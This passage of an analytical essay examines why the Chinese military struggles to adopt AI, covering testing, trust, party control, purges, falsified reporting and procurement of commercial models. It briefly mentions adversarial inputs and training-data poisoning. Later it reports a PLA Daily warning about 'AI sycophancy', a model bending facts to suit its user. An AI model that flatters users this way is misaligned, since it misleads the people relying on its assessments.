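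Real failures aren't independent. Jamming may knock out the report and the missile's guidance together. If failures always came together, this chain would work 90 percent of the time, but the failures might all come on the day when the enemy was jamming hardest. The PLA can also add backups. Two independent routes that each work 90 percent of the time give a 99 percent chance that at least one will work, which is the best argument for buying many cheap sensors. Two cameras under the same cloud wouldn't give that 99 percent chance, because the cloud could block both.

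### Why an officer might not believe the answer

Even if the chain works and the software recommends a strike, the officer in charge still has to decide whether to believe it. Many of Bresnick's authors doubted that officers would, and the worry they raised most often was explainability. A neural network turns an image into an answer through millions of calculations, none of which gives a reason that a person could check. An officer can verify the answer independently, which uses up the time the AI was supposed to save, or accept it unchecked. Officers who understand little about AI will find it harder to know which to do.

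Robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions change, is a separate problem. For example, a model trained in clear weather may have to handle smoke, rain and a ship with an unfamiliar mast. Another concern was adversarial inputs, which are deliberate changes to a system's input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, that cause it to make a mistake. An opponent who got into Chinese networks might instead contaminate the training data or tamper with the algorithm. The PLA might not know this had happened, so users could lose trust even in a system that was working perfectly.

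Bresnick stressed this caution because some American accounts portray China as untroubled by unreliable military AI. Many of the writers he read feared that such systems would hit civilians or friendly forces, or start or escalate a war. They also argued that soldiers don't use equipment they don't trust.

Language models have changed these worries but not ended them. A chatbot can generate an explanation for its recommendation, but the explanation may have little to do with how it produced the recommendation. Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors worried about hallucinations, in which a model makes things up, and "information cocoons", in which users see only what the software has selected and stop looking elsewhere. Some feared errors so unlike human ones that nobody would think to check for them. Researchers at the PLA's Army Research Institute have developed a framework for assessing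 how vulnerable different AI systems are. This is a sensible start, but a framework in a journal doesn't show that anyone has assessed the systems in use.

Proposed "zero-trust" networks would make tampering harder by repeatedly checking every user and device. Some authors favoured blockchain, a shared record that is difficult to alter secretly. It could show whether someone had changed a label after an analyst entered it, but not whether the analyst's label was correct.

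### Three hundred trials without a failure

Testing could give officers better grounds for trust than explanations can. People fly in aircraft they can't explain, partly because somebody has tested them thoroughly. The writers Bresnick reviewed thought the PLA's arrangements for testing AI were weak. They said that it lacked common standards, that trials were expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that it was unclear how to measure a machine's intelligence. One complaint was that developers were building combat systems in "scattered and chaotic conditions". Several also argued that the PLA should test each part alone and then again as part of the larger system, since a drone that flies well by itself may still collide with others in its swarm.

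Showing that a system rarely fails takes many trials. Suppose the PLA wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a targeting system fails less than 1 percent of the time. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which drops below 5 percent at 299 trials. So the PLA needs about 300 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 470 in total. To show a failure rate below one in a thousand, it needs about 3,000 without a failure.

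No navy will fire 300 expensive missiles at moving ships to test software. It can run 300,000 simulated trials in a morning, but those only show that the system works in the simulator. The trials also have to resemble war and differ from one another, so 300 runs on one calm afternoon off Hainan don't count as 300 independent trials. When engineers retrain the model because the US Navy has changed its ships, the old results no longer strictly apply.

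Jobs that can tolerate more failures need far fewer tests. Showing that a failure rate is below 10 percent takes only 29 trials without a failure, which a warehouse can run safely in a morning. This may be one reason the PLA's visible uses of AI are in logistics.

China has tightened its general rules on weapons testing since many of these complaints appeared. Janes reported that Xi signed regulations on testing military equipment, with 56 articles, in February 2022, partly to align standards and evaluations. A Beijing analyst quoted by Chan, a *South China Morning Post* reporter, said their main purpose was to give the PLA, as the user of the weapons, the final decision. That should make it harder for a manufacturer to approve its own product. But the PLA also has to know what to measure, and the right measurements are much better established for a missile's engine than for an AI model faced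 with an unfamiliar ship. Xi's call in July 2026 for rigorous, combat-oriented testing suggests he thinks testing still needs to improve.

Common standards are probably the most practical remedy that Chinese authors propose. They require no scientific breakthrough, and a military that takes orders from one party can impose them. If every service records radar contacts in the same format, engineers can combine the data, compare test results and replace one component without rebuilding the rest. Wang and colleagues found that Chinese researchers have proposed common measurement protocols and a platform for combining test data from different equipment. But converting older ships and aircraft will take years, and standards set too early could lock the PLA into a bad design. Common standards also wouldn't relieve the shortage of combat data.

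### Does the PLA expect too much of AI?

A military that knew all this might keep its hopes for AI modest. To see whether the PLA does, Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reports that 132 of them discussed the military use of AI.

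Forty of the articles proposed using AI for military decisions, but only ten proposed using it to understand the battlefield. The theorists thus paid far more attention to decision-making, the job for which China has the least useful data. This is not encouraging, although article counts are a crude measure of priorities and may partly reflect what commanders prefer to read about.

Writers in the *PLA Daily* acknowledged that intercepted signals and reconnaissance data arrive without labels, that enemies mix false information with true, and that methods that succeed on the civilian internet may fail in war. One suggested that AI would need quantum computers to learn fast enough to keep up with a battle. Takagi concludes that the PLA is deeply aware of AI's limits, and even that its reforms may rest on an overestimate of what AI can do.

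They were optimistic partly because they thought enough data and a large enough model would produce abilities that nobody had designed. They cited ChatGPT as evidence, and this argument looks stronger now because models have improved a great deal since 2023. They also argued from the game of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but its successor AlphaZero beat it after learning entirely by playing against itself. They suggested that AI might likewise learn to fight future wars without any human experience of war.

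If that is right, China's four decades of peace hardly matter. But Go has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and the program always finds out who won. A system that plays itself at war needs somebody to write the rules first, and it will become very good at winning under those rules, which is the simulator problem at a much larger scale.

The paper also suggests that AI may make today's military problems irrelevant, as cars did with horse manure in London. The city once had 300,000 horses, and their manure was a serious problem until cars replaced carriages. AI may have a similar effect, but the same could be said of any problem with any new technology.

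Takagi uses two examples from the 1920s to warn against both trusting and dismissing early enthusiasm for a new military technology. The Italian strategist Giulio Douhet and his followers believed that bombers alone could win wars by terrorising civilians, and the Second World War proved them wrong. But German officers were developing their ideas about tank warfare in the same decade, when tanks were still primitive, and in 1940 they defeated a French army that had more tanks and better ones.

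Takagi's conclusion that "the PLA" understands the limits may go a little too far. The people who wrote about unreliable labels may not be the people who wrote about AlphaZero, and neither group necessarily decides what a missile brigade will use. A better indication of the PLA's understanding would be whether it sends AI decision aids to ordinary units before testing them against an unscripted opponent.

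## Do party control and the officer corps slow AI down?

Party control probably slows AI most in high-level command, where the PLA hopes to gain the most from it. Software that helps to run a battle needs officers who will delegate to it, answer for its mistakes and report honestly when it fails, and the party's way of controlling the PLA discourages all three. Party control is much less of an obstacle to software that finds ships or counts spare parts.

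### Two people in charge

Most militaries put one person in charge of a unit, but the PLA puts two, a commander and a political officer (called a political commissar in larger units). According to War on the Rocks' *Ten Reasons Why China Will Have Trouble Fighting a Modern War*, they share responsibility for the unit's actions at every level, from the company, with roughly a hundred soldiers, to the highest headquarters. The political officer handles ideological training, morale and discipline, and has a role in promotions, so the commander has good reason to stay on friendly terms with them.

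When time is short, the commander can decide alone. But the unit's party committee still shares responsibility for that decision and will probably review it later, as *Building the Next Generation of Chinese Military Leaders* explains.

A commissar is therefore unlikely to delay the launch of an interceptor at an incoming missile, but hunting a ship leaves more time to talk. In the earlier example, an AI model saved a missile unit 14 minutes by finding the ship in a satellite image. If the commander and the commissar spent 14 minutes discussing whether to believe the model, they would lose all the time it had saved. No rule requires this discussion, but a commander who expects a review may want the commissar's agreement first. Outsiders don't know how often this happens. A second person may also catch a mistake, and the PLA has worked for years to make political officers better at tactics.

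### Who can let a machine decide?

Chinese researchers have built an AI that commands whole campaigns, but only in computer war games. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes a "virtual commander" at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College. Its makers modelled it on human commanders, including their personalities and weaknesses, and confined it to the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. They built it partly because there weren't enough human commanders for the simulations, according to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander*.

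The ban allows more limited delegation to machines. *PLA Daily* discusses arrangements in which a person approves each action, or sets limits for the machine and steps in when necessary. A ship's crew could let software fire at incoming missiles within such limits. But in a centralised military, a brigade commander may prefer to ask headquarters rather than set the limits alone. If the theatre command has to approve every AI recommendation, faster software at the brigade will speed up decisions very little.

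CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* argues that intelligentization is meant to produce highly centralised decisions. The American ideal, by contrast, is mission command, in which a senior officer sets the aim and juniors choose how to achieve it. The dissertation *China's Command Revolution* found that Chinese leaders adjust how much freedom they allow according to the type of warfare and the level of command, so the contrast is less sharp in practice. For example, the party may allow an air defence crew freedom that it would not allow a missile brigade.

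A human officer takes the blame for a decision delegated to AI, no matter who delegated it. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports that a *PLA Daily* article argued on New Year's Eve 2024 that AI must remain a tool under human judgement so that somebody stays accountable. This is a sensible safeguard, and other militaries have similar principles, but it gives cautious officers an awkward choice. Officers who follow the software and sink a tanker by mistake have to explain why they trusted a machine that nobody in the room understood. Ignoring the software and missing a carrier is a more ordinary mistake. The easiest course is to consult the AI and follow it only when it agrees with what headquarters already wants. Sharing responsibility with a commissar might make some commanders bolder, since the commissar would also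 be blamed.

### What 145,000 articles can tell us

The PLA has said for years that AI can't replace human commanders. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Jaehwan Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026, narrowed them to about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control, and looked in those for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases, such as "the commander decides". The number of articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision over AI-enabled operations, or the responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

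That is a 3.4-fold increase, but the number of the newspaper's articles that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems also rose over the same years, from 967 to 2,513. The share of these articles that affirmed the commander's authority rose only from 4.7 percent to 6.1 percent.

Lim cautions that the counts show only how often the newspaper uses certain language, because neither a person nor an automated classifier sorted the articles by meaning. An article could mention the commander's authority as a stock phrase and then discuss autonomous drones at length. Because the newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, it can show what the institution authorises but not what officers privately think.

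The articles defend human command mostly in professional terms. Language about commanders and battlefields outnumbers language about party control by well over 20 to one. Lim warns against overinterpreting this ratio, because an officer can use professional language to protect the officer corps from political interference as well as from algorithms.

### The "five incapables"

The party insists on human commanders, but its low opinion of them makes that insistence less reassuring. In 2015 Xi complained about the "five incapables", according to Shankar, a retired Indian general. The phrase describes officers who cannot judge a situation, understand what higher authorities intend, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle the unexpected. It was still in use in 2023, when the Pentagon included it in its report on China's military (Taipei Times, 2023).

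AI decision support could help such officers with some of this, for example by working out which units could arrive in time. It would help much less in unexpected situations, because that is when AI is most likely to be wrong and officers most need to overrule it. An officer who can't judge a situation without the software will also struggle to notice when the software is wrong. Officers and software could therefore perform well together in exercises but both fail at the same time in a war.

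Dennis Blasko, a specialist on the PLA, told a US congressional commission that such slogans are criticisms of the ability of "some" leaders, and that they start as full sentences and are later shortened to stock phrases. They come from many specific criticisms of individual units, so they probably have some basis. But they don't show how many officers fall short, and a slogan can stay in use after the problem it described is gone, since the leadership has little reason to drop one that makes officers study harder.

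### The purges

Xi's anti-corruption campaign reached the top of the PLA early. The party expelled two retired vice chairmen of the Central Military Commission, Xu Caihou in 2014 and Guo Boxiong in 2015, and investigated two of the commission's members in 2017. Many of the officers caught in the campaign had controlled appointments and promotions, so the campaign also cast doubt on how their subordinates had got their jobs.

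The recent purges have gone further, reaching the Rocket Force and corruption in its procurement. In October 2025 Miao Hua, who had run the PLA's political work, lost his party and military posts. Erickson (2025), citing the Pentagon, reports that by the end of that year the party had removed dozens of generals and admirals from every service and theatre command.

On 24 January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior general, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department, which is responsible for operational planning. Zhang was the most senior officer with combat experience, having fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam. The official charges were corruption and undermining the party's control. Outside analysts suspect either that Xi thought the two men were holding up modernization or that they had built too much political influence.

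The Politburo expelled both men from the party and the military in September 2026, and a party meeting in October confirmed the expulsion of 16 military figures, including them, as Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026) reports. Lim had argued in August that Xi could refill the commission at a single such meeting if he wanted to, but five of the seven seats were still empty after the October meeting. James Char, a Singapore-based scholar, doesn't expect the party to fill them until its congress in late 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026).

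Lower down, the party has been replacing people faster. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that by August newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, while acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior posts. The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reports that by November observers had identified new theatre commanders from their insignia and seats at a meeting in Beijing. The theatre commands matter a good deal for AI because they link the services' sensors and weapons.

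A drone unit can keep testing its software after its superiors are removed, but connecting the Navy's radars to the Rocket Force's missiles is harder. Someone senior has to settle disputes over data formats, access and money, then stay in the job long enough to make sure the services comply. An acting commander has less authority to do this and more to lose if the project fails.

Observers disagree about how much damage the purges have done. Ruby Osman, of the Tony Blair Institute in London, thinks the PLA has protected routine operations but finds it hard to imagine that complex ones haven't suffered. Tian Shichen, a former Chinese defence ministry official, argues that removing corrupt officers makes the force more effective. That could be true in the long run, especially if they had been selling promotions or buying bad equipment. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, points out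 that the Pentagon found continued progress towards the 2027 goals. But the Pentagon's report came out a month before the investigations of Zhang and Liu, so it is little help in judging their effects.

### Who dares to report that it failed?

AI developers need to hear about failures. If a ship-recognition model mistakes a tanker for a carrier, somebody has to report it so engineers can retrain the model. In the PLA, that report may embarrass the commander who praised the system and the superior who paid for it. Analysts cited by ABC News say the party's discipline drive now also covers officials who perform badly. Even an honest failure can therefore be risky to admit.

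Small distortions add up as reports move up the chain of command, even if nobody tells an especially large lie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile brigade's system fails in 30 of 100 trials, and that each of three levels of command leaves out a third of the failures it hears about. The first reports 20 failures, the second about 13 and the third about 9. Beijing then believes the system works 91 percent of the time, when it actually works 70 percent of the time.

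The leadership knows that units fake results. Lim notes that disciplinary regulations from the end of 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". *PLA Daily* used the term "data fabrication" six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. The newspaper also discusses the technical side of data in some detail. Its articles linking AI to data quality or training data rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, with another 71 in the first half of 2026.

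Lim searched for articles that connected false reporting with AI and found none that said officers under political pressure might corrupt the data that military AI depends on. The articles he found were about civilian statistics, enemy manipulation or technical flaws. He suggests that PLA specialists may not have seen the connection, or may be unable to publish it because it would blame Xi's own campaign. Lim doesn't think open sources can settle which explanation is right, but the second is much more likely, because the connection isn't hard to see and the regulations suggest that somebody in Beijing is already worried about half of it.

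Lim's further claim that the PLA can't fix a problem it can't discuss in its own newspaper seems too strong. Militaries have classified reports, inspectors and closed meetings, and Beijing could send its own testers to a brigade without explaining in print why it distrusts the brigade's figures. But the silence does make it harder for ordinary officers and engineers to learn from one another's failures.

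The effect also depends on the type of AI. Software that advises commanders relies on readiness reports, supply records and personnel files, which many people have a chance to distort. Political investigations don't change what a radar records. As Lim points out, this makes targeting and undersea tracking much less vulnerable than decision support. Automatic recording could protect more of the data, provided that units don't switch it off when an exercise goes badly.

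The software might flatter its users too. In June 2026, *PLA Daily* described "AI sycophancy", in which a model changes the facts to suit its user's biases, as a "severe threat" (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). A commander whose staff already hide bad news could then get the same misleading assessment from the software.

### Equipment that stays in the storeroom

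A less political obstacle is that many soldiers may not know how to use the new systems. In May 2026 *PLA Daily* warned that some units had too few specialists, put little trust in their systems and hadn't studied how new equipment worked, according to The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China’s rapid weapon development?*. Some kept the equipment locked away as "treasured assets".

Commanders have reason to lock an expensive drone away if they expect more trouble for breaking it than for not learning to fly it. The PLA can then field a system on paper while nobody gets better at using it. The article didn't name the units or say how common the problem was. Still, the newspaper usually shows new weapons performing well, so a warning like this deserves some attention.

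The complaint is also old. *The New PLA Joint Headquarters and Internal Assessments of PLA Capabilities*, from about 2016, quotes an official Chinese outlet as saying that the PLA had many cutting-edge weapons but not enough soldiers to use them. Ten years of similar complaints don't prove that the PLA failed to improve, because its equipment kept changing, and a force that receives new systems every year will always have some people who are still learning to use the last ones.

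AI raises the standard that officers must meet. A gunner can learn to use a new gun by firing it and seeing where the shells land, but an officer with an AI decision aid needs some understanding of probability, of what the training data left out, and of how a confident answer can be wrong. A brigade also needs a few people who can tell whether a model is broken or the problem is just difficult, and civilian technology companies want to hire the same people.

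The Information Support Force and its new engineering university should help. A PLA university also began recruiting civilian students in June 2025, which widens the supply of technical talent. But students who started that year have not yet graduated, and the PLA will need instructors who understand both AI and combat, who are rare anywhere.

The new force shows some signs of learning in the field. A few months after it was created, one of its regiments joined an exercise in Tanzania and set up networks linking command posts there to a theatre headquarters in China. Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, considers this valuable experience because the unit was working in unfamiliar surroundings. The exercise was small, with roughly a battalion taking part, and nobody jammed the signals as the US military would, but connecting distant headquarters is the kind of work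 AI will depend on.

### Could distrust speed AI up?

If leaders don't trust their officers, they may want AI more. CSET's *China’s AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, suggests that China's leaders may look to AI decision support to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Nouwens similarly suggests that if corruption at the top continues, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to bypass officers whose loyalty it doubts. AI can also partly substitute for experience through war games and models that predict how a battle might go, as described in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025).

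Lim objects that *PLA Daily* gives almost no support to replacing commanders with AI. This is good evidence about official doctrine but weak evidence about Xi's intentions, because the newspaper could hardly announce that he wants software to replace generals he distrusts. The procurement notices don't establish his intentions either, because units wrote them, and an overworked staff officer might want decision support for ordinary reasons. Knowing who sees the output would be more revealing. A system that sends its recommendations to Beijing and the local commander at the same time would look like a tool for supervising that commander.

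Distrust could well increase the money and attention that AI gets, but to make a command brain work, Xi would have to trust the people who built it. Someone has to choose its data, decide how many losses are acceptable and update it during a war. An engineer could change what the system recommends without the leadership noticing, and the party has much less practice at checking model weights than at watching for generals who might disobey orders. Nouwens treats AI command as a distant prospect and lists political risk among the main obstacles, along with bias, unreliable systems and shortages of talent and trustworthy data.

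The better argument for central control is that the party can impose common data standards, which a military with more independent services might argue about for years. But whoever gives the order needs to know which standard to choose, and Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector, have no obvious expertise in radar data. Central control probably helps more once specialists have agreed on an answer than when a junior engineer has to tell a powerful headquarters that its answer is wrong.

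### Built to rule or built to fight?

How much this matters depends partly on what the PLA is for. In a RAND paper, *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, Timothy Heath (2025) argues that it exists mainly to keep the Communist Party in power. On this view, new ships and missiles mainly make the party look strong and successful. A government that fears its own military promotes loyal officers over able ones, divides authority and keeps decisions at the top, all of which make the military worse at fighting. Heath points to the PLA's poor performance in Vietnam in 1979, after years of political work and internal strife. He also observes that China's leaders haven't prepared the public for a major war, whereas Vladimir Putin did so by publicly airing grievances before he invaded Ukraine.

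If Heath is right, the barriers to AI will be hard to remove because they help the party keep control of the military. The party would welcome AI that impresses visitors at a parade or monitors its officers, but it would be much slower to accept AI that lets a brigade keep fighting after losing contact with Beijing.

Tirk replies that this description is out of date. The People's Armed Police, a separate paramilitary force, now handles most internal security, and in 2018 the party put it entirely under the Central Military Commission. Long-range missiles and AI for processing battlefield data are not much use against protesters. The PLA also uses its operations around Taiwan as practice, an approach its own writers call using "the enemy to train the troops". Tirk doesn't think the PLA has reached its 2027 goals, but he thinks it is seriously trying to.

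Tirk has the better case on what the PLA is trying to do. Few governments would spend this much on aircraft carriers, satellites and joint exercises just to look impressive, and a military can prepare for a war that its leaders would rather avoid. But a police force that can deal with crowds doesn't protect the party from a disloyal general, so the party still has reasons to keep its commissars and purge its commanders. Heath's point about the drawbacks of political control therefore holds even if he is wrong about the PLA's main purpose.

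Tirk expects the January removals to keep the commission from doing its strategic work and to hinder theatre commands in large joint operations, but he expects little disruption to ordinary combat units. If he is right, a destroyer's crew could still improve its own AI target recognition, but the theatre headquarters would struggle to combine the crew's findings with those of other units.

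## Can it buy AI from companies and spread what works?

The PLA is good at buying AI in small pieces. It has thousands of willing suppliers, and it can download powerful commercial models for free. It is much less clear whether the PLA can take a tool that works in one unit and supply it to the rest of the force. That requires steady funding, someone in charge of maintenance, and suppliers the PLA trusts with its secrets.

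### Who sells to the PLA

State-owned conglomerates build most of China's major weapons. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), for example, makes radars, command systems and software for drone swarms. The PLA also commissions work from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, and from universities, especially the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which have deep ties to the arms industry. Nontraditional vendors, which report no state ownership, are a newer group. One of them, iFlytek Digital, has won contracts for speech translation and decision support.

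Military-civil fusion is supposed to bring in more such companies, but paperwork has long kept many of them out. *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises*, a 2014 Chinese policy document translated by CSET, describes four hurdles. A private company might need a certificate that it could keep secrets, another for its quality controls, a licence to develop and make weapons, and a review of its fitness as a military contractor. More sensitive work required more of these. The document acknowledges that reviews were cumbersome and approvals slow, and promises improvements by the end of 2015.

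In 2017 the PLA invited private companies to take part in more than 2,000 projects worth an estimated 6 billion yuan, according to Zhou, a *South China Morning Post* reporter. But Proto Thema's *China opens military contracts worth billions of yuan to private companies* (2017) quoted He Qisong, a defence specialist in Shanghai, as saying that private companies could "hardly gain any trust from the army" on secret matters. Further reforms followed, including one under the national plan for 2021 to 2025 that Grevatt described in *China launches ‘deregulation trial' for private sector defence contractors*. These later reforms suggest that the earlier ones had not removed the barriers.

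Secrecy is a particular problem for AI. A company without clearance can sell the PLA a ship-recognition model, but it can't see the classified images that would improve the model or the network it has to connect to. People inside the PLA then have to do the hardest work, which is training the model on those images and connecting it to the network.

Money is another complaint. Observatorio Global UDLAP reports that in August 2026 an employee at a leading Chinese technology company told the *South China Morning Post* that strict cost control and long procurement cycles made it hard for private firms to fund long-term research. The claim comes from one anonymous person who would benefit from better terms. It can be consistent with the schedules of three to six months that Probasco and colleagues found in the PLA's requests, because a delivery schedule starts only after the PLA has signed a contract,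 and a company still has to pay its engineers while it waits for the next one.

### Who wins the contracts

The best evidence on who wins military AI contracts in China comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a CSET study of 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. It found that 1,560 organisations won at least one contract, and it looks closely at the 338 that won two or more after counting subsidiaries with their parent organisations.

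| Supplier | Repeat winners | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |

(The number of contracts for state-owned enterprises is an estimate from their average contract and the share of notices that gave a value.)

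The PLA buys AI from many nontraditional vendors but still gives its larger AI jobs to the organisations that build its weapons. Among repeat winners, nontraditional vendors won nearly half of the contracts but only about a quarter of the disclosed money, while state-owned enterprises won about 63 percent of the money. CETC won 90 contracts, and iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and most were small.

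These figures cover only public contracts, and about a quarter of the notices gave no value. The real gap is probably wider, because secret contracts for major weapons go mostly to state-owned firms. All the disclosed contracts in the study came to $535.5 million over two years, a tiny fraction of a defence budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.

McFaul and colleagues also found that nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, close to the 63 percent for state-owned enterprises. They took this as a challenge to the idea that state firms face little competition. The evidence is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge, each notice names only the three most competitive bidders. The calculation also excludes organisations that won fewer than two contracts, and more than half of the 3,789 bidders in the full dataset won none.

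A "nontraditional" vendor may still have ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, reports no state ownership, but its founder used to be a deputy director at a state-owned aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments have invested heavily in it. McFaul and colleagues say that many of the vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. Such ties may be how young companies get through the secrecy reviews.

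This group of suppliers is not entirely new. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a CSET study, examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 and identified 273 suppliers, most of them private technology companies founded after 2010. It estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate covered the whole military, so the smaller total in the 2025 study doesn't mean that spending fell. Together, the two studies suggest that private companies were already selling plenty of AI to the PLA by 2020 but still hadn't displaced the state-owned firms four years later.

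### Commercial models on closed networks

PLA units have since begun to ask for commercial models by name. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Private firms won most of the contracts to build them. Reuters found about a dozen such tenders in 2025, according to Taiwan News. Both numbers are small for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day.

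More recent evidence comes from a November 2026 joint report by the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China. The report is mainly about American companies that use Chinese models, but it also cites PLA purchasing records, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes.

In October 2024 a notice called for GLM models, made by the Beijing company Zhipu, on a military office network. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A request for comments in May named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax, all to run on an internal military network with no internet access. The project would use them to write software and build AI agents to carry out tasks. In July one notice specified DeepSeek or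 Qwen to help with medical records, and another specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems. The model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

These records show what the PLA wanted to buy. The committees didn't identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The records also provide little evidence about whether the AI companies helped, because the PLA can run an open-weight model on a closed network without telling the developer.

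The committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is thought to include electronic spying and cyber espionage. The committees inferred, with "moderate confidence", that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but they didn't say what the visitors discussed. The visits could also have been ordinary sales meetings, since the PLA had already sought Zhipu's models for office use, though repeated visits by a customer are still worth noting. The IANS report includes no reply from Zhipu. When Reuters asked about military use of Chinese AI in 2025, DeepSeek and the defence ministry didn't respond, and Huawei declined to comment on its chips, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*.

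The chairmen want Washington to restrict Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress military links. But the purchasing records are specific, and CSET researchers have separately reviewed PLA requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. They describe this review in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. There is little doubt that the PLA wants these models.

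It is less clear how well they work in the field. Experts at a PLA artillery and air defence academy wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small autonomous platforms, according to Cheung and Lau. Other Chinese specialists reported unstable response times, overaggressive target assignments and tests with too few samples. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged that leading Chinese models could support intelligence analysis and operational planning. It added that energy use and delays had so far prevented wide deployment, according to a Chinese summary on Huxiu (2026). Models have improved since the 2025 tests, but a closed network delays the benefit because someone has to bring in each new version, retest it and check that it still works with everything connected to it.

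### After the trial ends

A successful trial gives one unit a working tool. It is hard for any military to turn that tool into a programme with a budget, a manager and users across the force. Americans in the defence business call the gap between trial and programme "the valley of death".

One obstacle is that units choose their AI tools separately, so the tools may not work together. A naval base might buy a ship-recognition model that reports positions in one format, while a missile brigade buys targeting software that expects another. Engineers can write a translator between the two, but connecting 20 such tools directly to one another could take up to 190 translators (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and a change to one tool could break 19 of them. With a common standard, each tool needs only one adapter, but a unit with six months and a small budget has little reason to pay for a standard that mostly helps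 other units.

Maintaining an AI model is less exciting than inventing one, and it is easy to leave to somebody else. If the US Navy changes its ships' appearance a year after a model is delivered, the model's accuracy could drop with nobody assigned to retrain it, because the company has moved on to its next bid and the officer who ordered the model has a new post. Large state-owned firms have an advantage in upkeep because they already maintain ships and radars over decades, but according to Probasco and colleagues they have historically struggled to develop the technologies needed for intelligentization.

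Spreading a system can also cost much more than testing it. A trial with a nontraditional vendor might cost $170,000, which is about average. If 30 units then each need a $50,000 server, and two engineers in total are paid $60,000 a year each to keep the model up to date, the first year of wider use costs $1.62 million, nearly ten times as much as the trial. The server and salary figures are invented, and they leave out training and security. That is cheap for a military, but a local unit can't approve it for the whole force. Someone higher up has to budget for it, probably at the expense of something else.

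Outsiders can't see how often PLA projects end at this stage. McFaul and colleagues note that a company that does well on a public contract may then get invitation-only or sole-source work that is never made public. Some trials that seem to have been dropped may therefore have become secret programmes.

### Fake bids and bad products

Corruption makes it harder for the PLA to learn which products work, which it must know before it can spread them. When bidders agree beforehand who will win, the PLA pays more and may never see the best product. A company that lies about its experience can win a job that it can't do, and an officer who has taken its money has a reason to approve the result. Flaws in software are also easier to hide than flaws in steel, because the seller can choose the images for the demonstration. The warship detector that did well on its own dataset but badly on a new scene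 would have passed a demonstration that used images from that dataset, without anyone cheating.

*The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (QOSHE, 2026), by policy analyst Charles Sun, describes Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company with 266 employees that had clearance for classified projects and had won some of the PLA's largest contracts for DeepSeek systems. In February 2026 the PLA banned the company from all military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding materials.

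Sun argues that the speed that helps small firms win also tempts them to exaggerate, and that purges have weakened the offices meant to check them. This is plausible, but one case is weak evidence for his conclusion that something is "deeply wrong" with the PLA's AI procurement. The ban shows that somebody was checking, and because it concerned the company's bidding documents, it doesn't show whether the systems the company delivered worked.

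Established companies also cheat. SecurityWeek's *China's Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans* reports that Natto Thoughts, a threat intelligence group, found at least 21 penalties for bidding misconduct by Chinese cybersecurity companies between 2021 and 2026. None concerned technical failures. The PLA suspended TopSec, a leading security company, in 2024 after accusing it of collusion on an Army contract, and banned it for life in January 2026. Natto Thoughts saw the crackdown as an effort to make procurement more professional, and thought the PLA still depended heavily on these firms.

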